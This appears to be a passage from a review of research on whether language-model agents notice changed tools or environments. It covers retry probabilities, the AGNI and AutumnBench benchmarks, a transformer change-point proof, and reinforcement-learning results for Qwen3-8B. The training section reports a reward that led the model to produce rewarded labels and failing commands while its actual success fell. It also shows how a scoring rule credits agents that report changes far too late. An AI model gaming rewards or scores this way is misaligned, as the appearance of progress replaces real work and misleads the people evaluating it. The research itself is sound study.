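In AGNI's tasks, the obstacle stays until the agent removes it or works around it, so repeating the same command is a mistake. In other settings, retrying is often reasonable, because a network call may fail once and work a second later. For a language-model agent, a tool that fails once is the closest equivalent to the robot's problem at the door.

Suppose a working tool fails at random on one call in 20, a removed tool fails every time, and one tool in 100 has been removed. After one failure, the chance that the tool is gone is 17%, and a second call would succeed 79% of the time. After two failures, the chance that it's gone is 80%, and a third call would succeed 19% of the time. With these numbers, the agent should usually retry once and then look for another method, unless another method would take much more time or money.

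The wording of an error can matter more than the number of failures. A working tool may well return "timed out", but it almost never returns "command not found". If a working tool returned "command not found" once in 100,000 calls, one such message would raise the chance that the tool is gone to 99.9%. A language model can use this evidence because it reads the message, whereas a detector that counts successes and failures would discard it.

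Retries also provide less evidence if the failures share a cause. During a one-minute outage, three quick calls will all fail, so together they are hardly more informative than one. An agent that waits between calls gets more evidence from them.

Since AGNI's changes all persist, the retry rates in the table don't show whether a model can tell bad luck from a missing tool. A model that abandoned every tool after one error would do well on this test but waste a lot of effort on an unreliable network. The researchers labelled recognition only on altered tasks, so the paper doesn't show the rate of false alarms, in which a model thinks an unaltered machine has changed. It also doesn't report the detection delay, which is the number of commands between the first evidence and the diagnosis.

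Other researchers have tested agents with failing tools and altered surroundings. According to the literature review in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, *Hell or High Water* (2025) varies which tools are available, and *When Tools Fail* (2026) varies how they respond. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), whose subtitle is "LLMs lack environmental curiosity", varies the contents of the agent's workspace. *Learning to Act Under Noise* (2026) trains agents in noisy environments, using task outcomes as the training signal. Outcomes alone can't distinguish giving up on a working tool from calling a broken one until the agent runs out of steps, because either error can make the agent fail.

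### Naming the step at which a rule changed

AutumnBench, the set of grid worlds from Warrier and colleagues, does penalise both early and late reports. An agent first explores a world without reward for as long as it likes, knowing that one rule will change during the test. It then enters a second version of the world, where the change happens at some point. This is easier than AGNI in one respect, because the agent knows a change is coming and only has to say when. The change also always produces an observation that was impossible under the old rules, so an agent that knew those rules perfectly could rule out chance.

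Models still did badly on these tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 19.8%, compared with 44.2% for filling in hidden parts of a picture and 55.8% for planning. Its average over the three kinds of task was 39.9%, well above the 27.5% of o3, the best of five models from 2025 that the researchers had tested first. (The others were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen3 model.) People averaged 90.2% and beat all five of the 2025 models on each kind of task.

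The human figure is higher than a typical participant's score because the researchers used the 80th percentile of the twenty people who attempted each problem to represent an engaged participant. Each model had only one attempt per problem, so chance could move Claude Opus 4.6's change-detection score by about six points.

The scoring rule also makes a score of 19.8% less impressive than it sounds. With t for the reported step and t* for the true one, a late report earns

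1.377 / (1 − (t/t*) × e^(−t/t*)) − 1.178

The score is 0.71 for a report at twice the true step and 0.44 at three times, but it never falls below about 0.2, so an agent that always reported the change far too late would still score about 20%. Warrier and colleagues also ran an agent that acts at random, and it triggered the change within 1,000 steps in about 80% of cases. If that agent always reported its last step as the time of the change, it would score at least 16%.

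A single score doesn't show whether an agent tends to detect changes late or raise false alarms. An average of 20% could come from an agent that always detects the change far too late, or from one that times it exactly right a fifth of the time and raises a false alarm otherwise. SAIL-ON's evaluators reported the false-alarm rate and detection delay side by side, but AGNI and AutumnBench don't report both.

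The way the models explored may partly explain their low scores. About an eighth of people's distinct actions were resets of the world, and another eighth were doing nothing, which shows how the world changes on its own. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before. None of the 2025 models used more than 7% of its actions on the two combined, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. An agent that doesn't repeat an action under the same conditions can't easily tell a fixed rule from chance, or an old rule from a new one. Warrier and colleagues note that the link between exploration and scores is only a correlation, and that they haven't tested whether more resets would raise the models' scores.

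The researchers also tested a simple program with direct access to each world's code. It ran the original and changed versions with the same random actions and reported the first step at which the pictures differed. Even with perfect knowledge of the rules and 10,000 repetitions, it did worse than people. This is probably partly because two runs of the same unchanged world can also differ if the world involves chance, so a difference between pictures isn't always evidence of a change.

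### Can a transformer find a change in its own context?

These failures might reflect a limit of the *transformer*, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, give evidence against that. They study sequences of inputs and outputs that follow one linear rule up to an unknown point and a different one afterwards. The best prediction averages over every possible date k for the change:

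prediction = the sum over k of (probability that the change came at k) × (prediction from the data after k)

This is close to the run-length method of Adams and MacKay. Dudley and colleagues prove that a transformer exists that computes this average to any desired accuracy. In their construction, an early layer keeps running totals of the data. The network then subtracts the total up to each candidate date from the latest total, which leaves the total since that date. It uses these differences to compute a prediction and a probability for each date, and combines them. If the network has no information about when the change might come, it needs a separate component to look up each candidate date, so a longer history requires a larger network.

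The proof doesn't show that training would find such a network, so the researchers also trained small transformers on sequences of 30 examples. These networks performed about as well as the ideal average. Their errors jumped at the change, and they needed several more examples to recover. A version that knew the date of the change in advance also did worse at that point, because it had no data on the new rule yet, but the other networks' errors were almost ten times as large. It was also more accurate before the change, because the others had to hedge against a change that hadn't happened yet. A version that learned the date one step after the change at first made the same large error as the networks that didn't know it, then immediately matched the version that knew in advance.

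The networks in these experiments were trained on sequences that always changed between the 10th and the 20th example, so they could learn when to expect a change, which gave them the equivalent of a hazard rate. Dudley and colleagues didn't test a language model, and their proof covers only a single change between linear rules. Their result suggests that a transformer can do this kind of calculation if its training rewards it, but a language model's training may contain few cases in which a familiar tool suddenly behaves differently.

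### Training on altered tasks

The AGNI researchers tested whether such practice helps. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each task it completes. The first row of the table shows the model before this training. The ordinary training used 8,000 unaltered tasks, and the mixed training used 4,000 of them together with an altered version of each.

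| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| Ordinary and altered tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| The same, with a stated purpose for each command | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

Ordinary training made the model better at its tasks but widened the gap between its scores on normal and altered tasks, so the model mostly learned strategies that rely on a normal machine. A training method that also taught the model to predict the terminal's output did better on altered tasks, at 26.3%, but still left a gap of 42 points.

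In the last row, the model had to label every command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. When the researchers also rewarded it for trying new fixes after a command it had labelled as diagnosing or revising, the share of failures it followed with one of those two labels within two commands rose from 31.5% to 88.2%. But the share of its commands that failed also rose, from 17% to 41%, and its success rate on altered tasks fell to 25.1%. The reward depended on labels and commands, and the researchers didn't check whether the diagnoses were right.

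Training on altered tasks could also make an agent too suspicious, so that it abandons methods that still work. The closest test of this is the success rate on original tasks, which rose slightly, from 56.9% to 59.8%. The training helped much less on a harder set of tasks from another source, where success on altered tasks rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.
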